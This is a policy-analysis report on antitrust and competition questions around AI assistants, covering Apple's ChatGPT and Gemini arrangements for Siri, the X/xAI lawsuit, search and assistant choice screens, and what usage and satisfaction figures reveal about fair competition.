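In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and the feature reached iPhones that December. When a question seems better suited to ChatGPT, Siri offers to forward it. The user sees the reply without opening the ChatGPT app.

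The agreement with Google instead covers Apple's Foundation Models, the AI models behind its own features. In a joint statement that Google published in January 2026, the companies announced that Apple would base the next versions of these models on Gemini. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for them. Someone who talks to the new Siri is still using an Apple product and may never learn that Google had a part in it.

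Apple (2026) calls this new version Siri AI. It can search a person's messages, emails and photos, for instance to find a restaurant a friend recommended or a hotel confirmation number. According to Apple's newsroom, the company released its main software updates on 14 September 2026 and added more languages to Siri AI on 26 October. Apple has delayed Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

| Term | ChatGPT in Siri | Gemini models behind Siri |
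|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | "Expressly not exclusive", according to Apple | Reportedly not exclusive, but the joint statement is silent on this |
| Length | Undisclosed | "Multi-year", exact length undisclosed |
| Payment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though reports estimate that Apple pays about $1 billion |
| User data | OpenAI receives the questions that users agree to send | The models run on Apple devices and on servers under Apple's privacy rules |

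The reported terms of the Gemini agreement deserve some caution, because TechBriefly's *Apple chose Google Gemini for Siri* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the lack of exclusivity and earlier press reports for the price. It also reports that Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google. Google has confirmed that it will work within Apple's rules on user data, according to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*.

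Apple's agreement with Google to use Gemini in Siri did not end its earlier agreement with OpenAI. Apple said in January that ChatGPT would stay in Siri, according to Particle News' *Apple Turns to Google's Gemini to Power Next‑Gen Siri in Multi‑Year Deal*.

### Other assistants on the iPhone

iPhone owners can download Claude, Grok or Google's own Gemini app, or use them in a browser. None of these has ChatGPT's place inside Siri. Before Apple's developer conference in June 2026, rumours suggested that Apple would let people choose which chatbot Siri consults, but Apple announced no such option there, as Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* notes.

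Siri also has better access to personal information. It can use data from other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the iPhone's search system, but this doesn't let Claude search the owner's messages. Siri has a further advantage in most countries because owners can't assign the side button to another voice assistant. Apple allows this in Japan, where a new smartphone law took full effect in December 2025, so the restriction elsewhere is a choice, not a technical necessity.

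A rival assistant on an iPhone is thus in much the same position as a downloaded assistant on Android. ChatGPT is a partial exception because Siri can send it questions, but this doesn't give it Siri's general access to the phone.

### The Texas lawsuit

Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth in August 2025. They alleged that Apple had 65% of the US smartphone market and OpenAI had 80% of the AI chatbot market, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. They sought billions of dollars.

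X and xAI argued that the agreement protected both Apple and OpenAI. As the only chatbot inside Siri, ChatGPT would receive questions from a huge number of iPhone owners, and OpenAI could use that activity to improve it while rivals fell behind. Apple, they alleged, feared that AI would produce "super apps", which combine many services in one app and make people care less which phone they own. Holding back companies that might build these apps would protect the iPhone. X and xAI also complained that Apple featured ChatGPT on its "Must-Have Apps" list and gave rivals less prominence in the App Store.

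Apple replied that the complaint identified no term that barred it from working with other chatbots. It told the court, "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful," according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. Apple added that rivals remained available as apps and on the web, and that X and Grok ranked high in its App Store charts. It also argued that antitrust law doesn't require it to sign up every chatbot at once, regardless of quality, safety or commercial terms. OpenAI argued that materials in the complaint contradicted the claim of exclusivity, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025).

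Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed in November 2025 with an order only a few sentences long. He thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. 9to5Mac's *Apple and OpenAI fail to dismiss Elon Musk's antitrust lawsuit* quotes the order as saying that it "should not be construed as a judgment" on the merits. The ruling therefore provides almost no guidance on whether Apple may pick a single partner.

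The two sides then fought over evidence. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al* records that the court refused X access to OpenAI's source code in January 2026. In May, the court allowed X to add Apple's head of software to the people whose files Apple had to search, but not its chief executive, Tim Cook.

### Apple leaves the case

On 14 September 2026, X and xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple. Their filing gave no reasons and did not mention a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The companies had reached a confidential settlement with Apple, and OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see it, arguing that the terms might undermine the claims OpenAI still faced. An agreement to put Grok into Siri, for example, would make it harder to argue that OpenAI had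 shut Grok out, though nothing public indicates that Apple agreed to this.

Pittman asked for a copy of the settlement to read in private. He then refused OpenAI's request to see it because it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

The claims against OpenAI continue. Pittman first scheduled the trial for a four-week period starting on 19 October 2026. *Apple, AI, and the Fight for Consumer Choice*, by the lawyers Pascarella and Hasskamp (2026), gives a later date of January 2027, but it was written in August, before Apple left the case. A trial could still establish whether the agreement was exclusive in practice. It is less likely to change the iPhone, because a court would normally have difficulty ordering Apple, no longer a defendant, to open Siri.

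### How strong was the claim?

Apple's point about the contract is good but doesn't settle the matter, because a contract can be exclusive in practice even if its terms are not, as in the search case. ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot in Siri two years after Apple announced the feature. To rely on that, X and SpaceXAI would have to show that the agreement was the reason. Apple may have waited for other reasons, such as the work of adding another outside assistant safely or its plans for a new Siri.

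Harm to competition would be harder to prove. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) puts Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market at nearly 30% by August 2026, about four times its level in December 2024. ChatGPT was available through Siri throughout that time, and this placement evidently did not stop Gemini's growth. But Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, while xAI had no phone operating system of its own. The placement could therefore still have hurt smaller rivals.

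The idea that Apple was using OpenAI to protect the iPhone also fits poorly with later events. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). Apple now seems to regard its partner as a possible competitor in devices. That doesn't prove what Apple was thinking in 2024, but strengthening OpenAI would have been a strange way to keep AI from threatening the iPhone.

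### Does the Gemini agreement repeat the search deal?

Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School argues in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) that the Gemini deal raises concerns similar to those about Apple's search deal with Google. The agreement again gives Google a place at an important access point on Apple's devices, though it formally leaves Apple free to use other models. iPhone owners could change their search engine in the settings, but Singh doubts that they will be able to change the model behind Siri. She also fears that having Gemini available will lead Apple to put less effort into its own competing model, much as Google's payments discouraged it from building a search engine.

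She acknowledges the important difference that Siri isn't yet the main way people reach AI, whereas Safari was the main way they reached the web. Most people use separate AI apps or websites. She expects assistants built into devices to become more important as they improve.

Defenders of the agreement compare Gemini to a camera lens. Apple chooses who makes the lenses in its phones, and nobody thinks buyers should be able to pick a different supplier. Singh replies that an AI model may be closer to general infrastructure, like a search engine or an operating system, because it affects what information people see and which businesses they find.

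The lens comparison works better than she allows, as long as Apple really controls the product. A search in Safari takes people to Google's own page, while someone who asks Siri a question stays in Siri. Under the published terms, Google supplies the technology but gains neither a direct relationship with the user nor the records that kept its search engine ahead. If a better model appears, Apple can switch suppliers for every iPhone owner at once, without any of them having to change a setting.

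Apple also reportedly pays Google for Gemini, whereas Google pays Apple in their search deal. Apple would therefore save a fee by building its own AI model, while launching its own search engine would put Google's payments at risk. The saving may be too small to justify the cost of a leading model, but under the terms reported so far, Google isn't paying Apple to stay out of the business.

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement, concludes that Google is "apparently" subsidising Apple's use of its AI, because the reported fee for Gemini is small next to Google's yearly search payments to Apple. This would be a serious concern if the search payments depended on Apple's choice of AI supplier. The difference in size doesn't prove that they do, since Google was paying Apple similar amounts for search years before the Gemini agreement. The American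 search judgment already forbids Google from linking its payments for Safari to Apple's choices for Siri.

Apple's history with OpenAI supports the view that suppliers still have to compete for Apple's business. Apple partnered with OpenAI first, yet chose Google for the larger role. But one fair contest doesn't guarantee another, as Google's many years as Safari's default search engine showed.

Singh accepts that competition among AI models looks healthy and that the agreement has had no clear anticompetitive effect so far. She worries that the evidence a court needs will appear only when it is too late to reverse the damage. That is a good argument for regulators to watch the agreement, and perhaps for rules set in advance, but a plaintiff could prove little under the Sherman Act today.

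### Other routes to Siri

The US Justice Department has its own monopoly case against Apple, which survived a motion to dismiss in June 2025 and had no trial date as of August 2026. The department filed the case in March 2024, before Apple announced either AI partnership, and its complaint concentrates on areas such as super apps, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. Pascarella and Hasskamp believe the case could decide whether Apple may favour its own assistant, but that may be too hopeful given the complaint's focus.

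The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the European Commission has never designated one, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026). In March 2026, European broadcasters asked the Commission to designate assistants including Siri. A month later, the Commission concluded in a review that the law was well suited to AI and saw no need to amend it. The existing duties on iOS already apply to functions that Siri uses, but designation would put Siri itself under the DMA.

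### The missing terms

The most useful thing to know about the Gemini agreement would be what happens if Apple uses another company's model. Apple may be formally free to do so but still face a higher price, a minimum payment or the loss of some technical support. A volume discount can be ordinary, but one that Apple loses by giving a rival a modest share of Siri's work would look much more like exclusive dealing.

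The length of the agreement matters because the AI market changes fast. A two-year agreement would let OpenAI or Anthropic compete for the contract again soon, while a ten-year one could outlast several generations of models. The difficulty of switching suppliers could keep Apple with Google even after a short agreement ends. Apple is adapting Google's Gemini into its own models, and neither company has disclosed how much of that work Apple would have to redo with another supplier.

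The full payments between the two companies, including any discounts, would show whether Google is charging a normal price for Gemini or buying a place on Apple's devices. The contracts would also show whether Apple gives Google information it can use to improve Gemini. Apple could protect people's privacy by keeping their messages from Google and still report which kinds of request Gemini handles badly. Such reports would be valuable to Google, and competitors without access to Apple's devices would have no equivalent.

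## Do choice screens restore a real choice?

A choice screen asks people to pick a product from a list instead of accepting a default. It appeals to regulators because it lets users decide without banning anything. Its record in search is uneven. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that changes to default settings on Android cut Google's market share by less than one percentage point in the EEA, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. A screen probably has the most effect when people already want a rival product or have tried one.

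### How the design affects the result

Someone setting up a new Android phone in the EEA sees a list of up to 12 search engines. The one they tap becomes the default in Chrome and in the search bar on the home screen. The details of this screen matter a good deal, and Google has changed them several times since 2019.

The earliest Android choice screen didn't set a default. Decarolis and colleagues explain that from April 2019, people who opened the Play Store after an update saw five search apps and five browsers, and could install as many as they liked. But installing a rival search app didn't make it the default in the search bar or in Chrome. The later screens do change those two defaults, but they don't cover every way of searching. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) notes that Circle to Search, which looks up whatever a person circles on the phone's display, works only with Google.

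From 2020, Google sold places on the EEA screen in a quarterly auction for each country. An auction favours the companies that earn the most from each new user, which aren't necessarily the ones people most want to see. A search engine that shows few adverts can't bid as much. Rivals objected, and Google later made the places free and picked the top five by market share, according to Decarolis and colleagues.

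Google shows the choice screen during setup, so people who keep a phone for years rarely see it. The CMA estimates that the British version reaches about 20% of Android devices in use each year. Many of the people who see it know little about the alternatives, and some confuse search engines with browsers.

Someone also has to check that the screen appears. Microsoft agreed in 2009 to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, but a technical error removed it from one version of Windows between May 2011 and July 2012. About 15 million users did not see the screen, and the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million.

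### Why Russia differed from the EU

Russia's choice screen followed a 2017 settlement between Google and the Federal Antimonopoly Service, which had fined the company 438 million roubles. Decarolis and colleagues attribute the differences in the remedies' results to how many users each one reached, how it was designed and local market conditions.

The effect of a choice screen probably depends a lot on local conditions. Russia had Yandex, a domestic search engine that many people already used and liked. Some of them may have wanted Yandex but stayed with Google because it was the default, so asking them to choose was enough to make them switch. No rival to Google was as popular across the EEA. This fits the Bing experiment, in which very few Google users chose Bing when the researchers only asked them to choose.

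The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the research, summarised by VoxEU, put the effect at under two points in the EEA, seven in Russia and twelve in Turkey. The estimates for the EEA and Russia have since changed, but the EEA effect was by far the smallest in both versions. Turkey's remedy also didn't rely on a choice screen, so its result is better evidence about defaults in general.

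British data are similar to those from the EEA. According to the CMA, a large majority of people who saw the Android choice screen chose Google in every month since April 2020. That is evidence that people prefer Google, though those who have never used another search engine are choosing between Google and several products they don't know.

There is little independent evidence on the newer screens under the DMA, for browsers or search. Since March 2024, Google has had to show its search screen in Chrome on iPhones, iPads and computers in the EEA, as well as on new Android devices. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports DuckDuckGo's claim, based on its own data, that its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five. Because a search engine reaches the top five by becoming more popular, the better position may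 not explain the whole increase.

The effect of a choice screen can fade even after people choose another search engine. ICLE told the CMA that earlier choice screens had "modest and short-lived effects" on markets. In October 2026, DuckDuckGo complained that an update to Samsung's version of Android had put Google's search bar on the home screens of people who used other search engines. Belfiore (2026), in *DuckDuckGo pointe les dark pattern de Google sur Samsung One UI*, notes that owners can remove the bar. Those who leave it there may go back to using Google without deciding to.

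### Choosing before or after trying a rival

Allcott and colleagues compared three policies using the model they built from the Bing experiment. Bing starts with 11% of the US desktop market in each case.

| Policy | Effect on market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points | A modest benefit |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | A loss worth $73 per person a year |
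| Bing as the default on every browser, followed later by a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost no change |

Allcott and colleagues simulated the choice screen at installation by removing inattention and switching costs for Chrome users. They did not change these users' low opinion of Bing, so most still chose Google in the simulation.

Making Bing the default everywhere would have a much bigger effect, mainly because of inattention. Many people who never reconsider their search engine would stay on Bing even though they strongly prefer Google. The resulting loss is $73, whereas the average person would gain only $6 a year if all the frictions in the model disappeared.

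The delayed screen uses the same temporary default but asks people to choose after they have used Bing for a while. Unlike a screen shown on the first day, it lets people judge Bing from experience, and it prompts those who dislike Bing but wouldn't have got round to changing the setting. Some people will also find Bing better than they expected.

This is the best case for choice screens in the research on search, but nobody has tried the policy in a real market. The average loss to users is near zero, but people who strongly prefer Google would have to put up with Bing for a while or change the setting themselves. The simulation also covers only two search engines. In practice, a regulator would have to decide which rival got the temporary default, and choosing Bing would help Microsoft more than DuckDuckGo or a newcomer. However, the model may understate the policy's benefits because it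 leaves out possible gains from stronger competition, such as more investment and better terms for advertisers.

### Britain's plan to list AI assistants

Google voluntarily shows choice screens in Britain, which currently list no AI assistants. The CMA wants to make a screen compulsory on new Android devices and in Chrome. Its first draft, in January 2026, would have allowed only services run and marketed with general search as a central part. In September, the CMA (2026) proposed admitting AI assistants that meet revised criteria, including technical and security requirements.

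According to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026), it had two reasons for the change: more people were using assistants to search, and Google had announced major changes to its search engine, which now leads more easily into a conversation with AI.

| Part of the plan | January draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of services shown | A "reasonable number" | Up to 12 |
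| First use of a new device or browser | A screen users can't skip | A screen users can't skip |
| Yearly reminder | The full screen again | A small notification that users can dismiss |
| Trial of another service | A "short, defined period" | At least a week |

Android users would also get a single setting for their default search service. They now have to change the default separately in Chrome and the home-screen search bar, and Chrome alone takes four to six steps. Services on the list would have to clearly credit publishers whose material they use.

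If more than 12 services qualify, the five most popular would appear on every screen and the other seven places would go to services drawn at random from the rest. With 25 qualifying services, for example, each of the 20 less popular ones would appear on 35% of screens (7 ÷ 20). Users could still open a list of the services not shown. The order on the screen would also be random, which would stop Google from putting itself at the top but wouldn't help services left off the screen.

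Google argues that AI assistants fall outside the search activity for which the CMA designated it, and that they could push smaller search engines off the choice screen and reduce traffic to publishers, EconoTimes reports. In the first round, Google called the proposed pop-ups disruptive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants UK regulators to treat ChatGPT as a Google Search alternative*.

The designation does exclude the Gemini assistant. But the proposed rule would govern the defaults in Google's own products, and a service can compete for those defaults without being subject to the designation. Still, as Google's argument implies, the CMA would be inconsistent in treating ChatGPT as a search service on the choice screen while treating Gemini as something else. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, wants assistants kept off the list until the designation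 covers Gemini. It says that assistants send publishers very few readers. The duty to credit sources may help, but people may not click even a clear link.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to qualify. In its response to the January draft, OpenAI (2026) calls ChatGPT "functionally very similar" to AI Overviews and AI Mode, both of which the CMA already counts as search. The comparison is convincing for questions that need information from the web, but less so for searches like typing "BBC" to reach the BBC's website, which two respondents doubted AI services could handle. OpenAI also objects to Google deciding which competitors qualify. Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. Google would therefore have a conflict of interest much like the one it has over certifying assistants on Android.

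DuckDuckGo thinks the September draft favours Google and the largest AI companies. For the first six months, Google could measure popularity by Play Store downloads, and people download ChatGPT for many purposes besides search. After that, popularity would depend on how often people picked each service on the screen. That measure is fairer, but services with a guaranteed place would have had half a year to build an advantage.

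DuckDuckGo also complains that about 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the full screen (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). The CMA told roundtable participants that coverage would grow as people replaced their phones (CMA, *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*). That could take years. The weaker yearly reminder at least addresses ICLE's point that repeated screens waste the time of people with settled preferences, but the inattentive people it is meant to reach are the most likely to dismiss a notification.

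The week-long trial is the most promising part of the plan because it lets people learn about a rival before settling on it. But it is much weaker than the simulation's delayed screen, which gives everyone experience of Bing, because the British trial reaches only people curious enough to ask for it. Even with a $1 payment, most searches in the Bing experiment stayed on Google, so few people are likely to volunteer for the trial without being paid.

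The plan also does not restrict Google's payments for defaults, so Google could keep paying to be the default in Safari. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, expects Google to keep its hold on distribution for that reason (KGI, 2026). The CMA says it will consider the payment agreements in light of the American search judgment.

The consultation closed on 9 October, and the responses are on the CMA's page *Google's general search services* (2026). The CMA was still analysing them on 5 November and expects to decide by the end of the year, according to Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026).

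### Switzerland's missing screen

A voluntary choice screen may not last, as Switzerland shows. On 14 July 2026, the secretariat of the Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) said that Google had recently removed the search choice screen from Android phones in the country. Digital Journal's *Swiss probe Google dropping search choice on Android phones* (2026) reports that the authority is looking into the removal.

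Switzerland is outside the EEA, so the DMA doesn't oblige Google to offer a choice screen there. The Swiss authority would have to rely on national law, and opening an inquiry doesn't establish that Google broke it. Britain's existing screens are also voluntary, so the Swiss case strengthens the argument for a binding rule, even if the screens change few people's choices.

### Does one choice suit an assistant?

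A search box sends each query to one search engine, so it makes sense to ask people which one they want. But many people use several AI assistants side by side. Someone might like Gemini for directions and Claude for drafting letters, and a screen that makes them pick one wouldn't reflect that. How much people give up by picking one depends on what the other assistants can still do. They should give up less on Android in the EU once rivals can use the phone's functions without being the default.

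The British plan deals with search, so it doesn't settle which assistant opens when a person calls for one. If someone chose ChatGPT on the choice screen, their queries in Chrome's address bar would go to ChatGPT, but a long press on a button could still open Gemini. At the CMA's roundtable, a publisher asked whether the screen would remain effective as assistants moved from the browser to the device. The anonymous *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* proposes separate screens for search engines and chatbots. This would keep ChatGPT from taking a search engine's place, though people would still have to choose a single option on the second screen.

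Some AI features also act before the user has asked for anything. A phone may offer a flight number during a call, or an operating system may pass a request to whichever AI model its maker prefers. A screen at setup can't cover every case, and the CMA warns that people make poor decisions when they are asked too often. It would be more practical to offer a choice for the few places where people start most requests, such as the main button and the wake phrase, and to let them turn off or reassign the automatic features in settings.

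A choice screen for AI assistants could well lead more people to switch than the search screen did in the EEA. ChatGPT is already more popular than Gemini, so it might gain from a choice screen on Android, as Yandex apparently did in Russia. But people who want ChatGPT can already download it, and a little-known assistant would probably gain very little. The screen could therefore reduce Google's advantage while strengthening ChatGPT, the market leader.

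A trial period may also work less well for assistants than for search. People can judge a search engine after a few days and go back to the old one with almost no effort. A new assistant starts with no memory of its user, so a week may make it look worse than it would after several months. After a longer trial, though, the temporary assistant may know enough about the user by the time the choice screen appears that leaving it is a nuisance. Letting users transfer their histories between assistants would ease both problems.

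The EU could require a choice screen for virtual assistants without a new law. Article 6(3) of the Digital Markets Act already provides for one when people first use a gatekeeper's assistant, though the Commission would first have to designate that assistant.

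## Do high usage and satisfaction show that competition was fair?

High usage and satisfaction show that people benefit from a product, but default placement can produce similar figures. More than a billion people a month use Google's Gemini app, and Google reports that AI Overviews make people happier with their search results. Neither fact shows whether those people would have chosen Google over a rival that was equally easy to reach. The best evidence for Google's side is that a competitor, ChatGPT, reached more than a billion weekly users without a major search engine or operating system behind it.

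### How companies count users

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which don't all count in the same way.

| Product | Latest figure | What a person probably has to do to count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | More than 2.5 billion a month (June 2026) | Make a search that brings one up |
| AI Mode | More than 1 billion a month (June 2026) | Use the conversational form of Google Search |
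| Gemini app | More than 1 billion a month (October 2026) | Use the app or its website |
| Copilot products | 150 million a month (October 2025) | Use any of several products |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | Use it from an account or a browser |

The search and ChatGPT figures are from EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, which notes that Google did not disclose how much its two search audiences overlap. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) confirms that Gemini has reached a billion users.

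The AI Overviews figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search. AI Overviews appear without users asking for them, and Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says users can't turn the feature off, although after each search they can pick a filter that shows only links. Google Search has more than 3 billion users, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), and AI Overviews appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If every search had a 40% chance of showing one, someone who searched five times a month would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one that month (1 − 0.6⁵). The real odds vary with what people search for, but a feature placed like this will reach most of Search's users whatever they think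 of it.

Google appears to count everyone who sees an AI Overview as a user of it. That makes sense for someone who reads the answer and leaves, but the count probably also includes people who scroll straight past it to the links.

AI Mode takes a little more effort because people have to enter a conversation, but Google has made that step easier. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), describes how the company merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one experience. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October data from the analytics firm Similarweb. That is a small share for a product with a billion monthly users, but a person needs only one visit a month to be counted. The same data show that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since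 January. This is better evidence of real interest, because people have to choose to ask a follow-up question, even if placement brought them to the first one.

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) traces the app's growth from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion. Alphabet's latest results include no figure for daily users or paying subscribers. In July, Pichai said that daily users had tripled in a year, but he didn't give the number. Google can evidently produce daily counts, since 9to5Google (2025) reports that it gave one of 75 million for AI Mode in October 2025. Without a daily count for Gemini, outsiders can't tell how many of the billion rely on it and how many opened it once by holding down a button.

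ChatGPT's total also has faults. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers. The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with a phone and a laptop could count twice. But OpenAI usually counts users by the week, which is stricter than counting by the month. The American Economic Liberties Project therefore probably understated ChatGPT's lead when it wrote that Gemini's 950 million monthly users nearly matched ChatGPT's billion.

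Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people what they use. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 44% said they used ChatGPT and 24% said they used Gemini. But surveys can undercount use, since people may forget, or never notice, an AI answer they didn't ask for.

### Satisfied compared with what?

Google told advertisers in 2025 that people who use AI Overviews are "increasingly happier with their results". Pichai (2026), in the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said that people love the AI features and are "coming back to Search more". Search Engine Journal objected that Google had never backed its claims about AI Overviews with data. Even with data, the claims would be about satisfaction with Google, while a fair contest depends on how Google compares with the alternatives.

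A typical satisfaction rating covers only the product a person used, so it does not show whether they would have preferred a competitor's. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes *SearchLog26*, a research dataset from an unnamed company's search engine, where a pop-up under each AI answer asked people to rate it from one to five. Someone who gave an answer a four found it useful, but the pop-up did not ask them to rate ChatGPT's answer, which they might have given a five or a three.

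Search companies also try to infer satisfaction from behaviour, which is harder now that many searches end without a click. The person may have found the answer on the page, which researchers call good abandonment, or may have given up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) used 12 experiments on a working search engine to test a measure meant to tell these cases apart. In one experiment, clicks rose while the estimated rate of good abandonment fell. In another, an older measure based on clicks got worse while good abandonment improved. The paper says its results don't prove that the measure captures satisfaction. The experiments compare two versions of the same search engine, which helps the company improve its product but provides no evidence about rivals.

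Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran an independent version of that comparison in January and February 2026. About 1,000 people installed a Chrome extension that randomly either kept AI Overviews in their Google results or removed them. MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that the people who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied than those who didn't.

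That result casts some doubt on Google's statements, but it isn't decisive. The experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists satisfaction as a secondary outcome, measured by a survey at the end. A survey of this size could miss a small improvement, or a large one on a few kinds of question. The experiment also found no change in how often people searched, but it was probably too small to detect the rise of 1.5% to 2% that Mehta accepted in the American search case. It does show that billions of people can see a feature every month even if removing it would make little difference to how they feel about search.

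### What a retention figure hides

Repeat use can mislead, although companies often treat it as stronger evidence than a satisfaction score because it reflects what people do. In the Bing experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 46% of the people who took $10 to make Bing their default for two days were still using it two months later. A company could present that as impressive loyalty to a product these people had not previously chosen, but the reasons they gave for staying suggest that their motives were mixed.

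| Reason for staying | Share of those who stayed | Points out of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot to switch back, or too much effort | 42% | 46 × 0.42 ≈ 19 |
| Preferred Bing | 38% | 46 × 0.38 ≈ 17 |
| Neither of these | About 20% | 46 × 0.20 ≈ 9 |

(The last row assumes that nobody gave both of the other reasons, and the points fall slightly short of 46 because of rounding.)

About 19 of the 46 percentage points therefore reflect inertia, and about 17 reflect preference. The 46% retention rate alone does not distinguish users who stayed because they liked Bing from those who stayed because they forgot about it.

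The split is only approximate because it relies on people's own explanations. Someone who now prefers Bing may have grown used to it, and someone who forgot to switch back may not have minded much. But the experiment's random assignment gives a similar result, with an 18-point gap in Bing's share between the group left with the new default and the group that had to choose. The two estimates cover different people and dates, so they could have differed more, but both suggest that inertia accounted for a large part of the total.

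A satisfaction survey of the people still using Bing would have missed the 54% who had left. If, hypothetically, those who stayed rated Bing 4 out of 5 on average and those who left rated it 2, a survey of current users would give a score of 4, while the average for everyone who had tried it would be about 2.9 (0.46 × 4 + 0.54 × 2). Defaults can also lower a product's score. When a product is hard to leave, more of its unhappy users stay and answer the survey, so its score may look worse than that of a rival whose unhappy users have all left.

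Low satisfaction is more informative than high satisfaction about whether competition was fair. Heavy use and good ratings could result from either fair competition or a successful default placement. If a heavily used product had poor ratings, however, a regulator would have good reason to ask why people kept using it.

### A better product can still be a worse deal

Even if people think Google's product is better, some of its quality may come from data Google gained by being the default. Mehta thought this effect was larger than Allcott and colleagues did. The argument is weaker for Gemini because there is little evidence that Google trained it on people's searches.

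Quality is also only part of what people get. Advertising and the collection of personal data make a free product less attractive, and a company with a default can afford more of both. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, call this burden the "charge", whether or not it involves money. In their model, a person stays with the default if:

**value of default − its charge ≥ value of rival − its charge − cost of switching**

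In a hypothetical example, the default product is worth 10 to every user and its charge is 4, for a net benefit of 6. The rival is worth 9 and its charge is 2, for a net benefit of 7. Users would be better off with the rival, but anyone for whom the effort of switching outweighs the extra benefit of 1 will stay with the default. The default product has higher quality and may keep most of its users, even though it offers them a worse deal.

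Chen and Schwartz find that this is the usual result in their model, under mild assumptions about how switching costs vary. A company with the default could keep everyone by offering as good a deal as its rival. But it normally earns more by raising the charge a little, which loses the people who switch easily but brings in more from everyone else. Bing would do the same if it held the default, so the result isn't a criticism of Google in particular.

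The model assumes that people know the quality of both products, but the Bing experiment found that they often didn't. It also relies on differences in switching costs, which were tiny in desktop search, though Chen and Schwartz expect much of the analysis to hold if status quo bias, rather than switching costs, keeps people with the default. They also acknowledge that a company such as Apple may choose a default partly to benefit its customers and not just take the highest bid.

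Rijo quotes Pichai describing Google's approach to AI in search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". People in 2026 may therefore be satisfied with a product that has less advertising than it will have once they depend on it. Many products launch this way, and OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT too. But early satisfaction scores are poor evidence about the deal people will get later.

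### Costs to publishers, advertisers and future rivals

User surveys can't measure harm to non-users, such as publishers. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives the clearest evidence so far of how AI Overviews affect publishers. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned who saw AI Overviews, so their evidence is stronger than the Pew comparison.

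The loss fell on sites that depend on unpaid links. Clicks on adverts didn't change, so Google's advertising income was apparently unaffected. Google argues in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that AI Overviews send websites better visitors, even if there are fewer of them for some questions. But the researchers report in ProMarket that they found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how quickly they left.

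Broader figures on publishers warrant more caution. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. It also says that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't explain all of that traffic loss, because Google didn't launch them until 2024.

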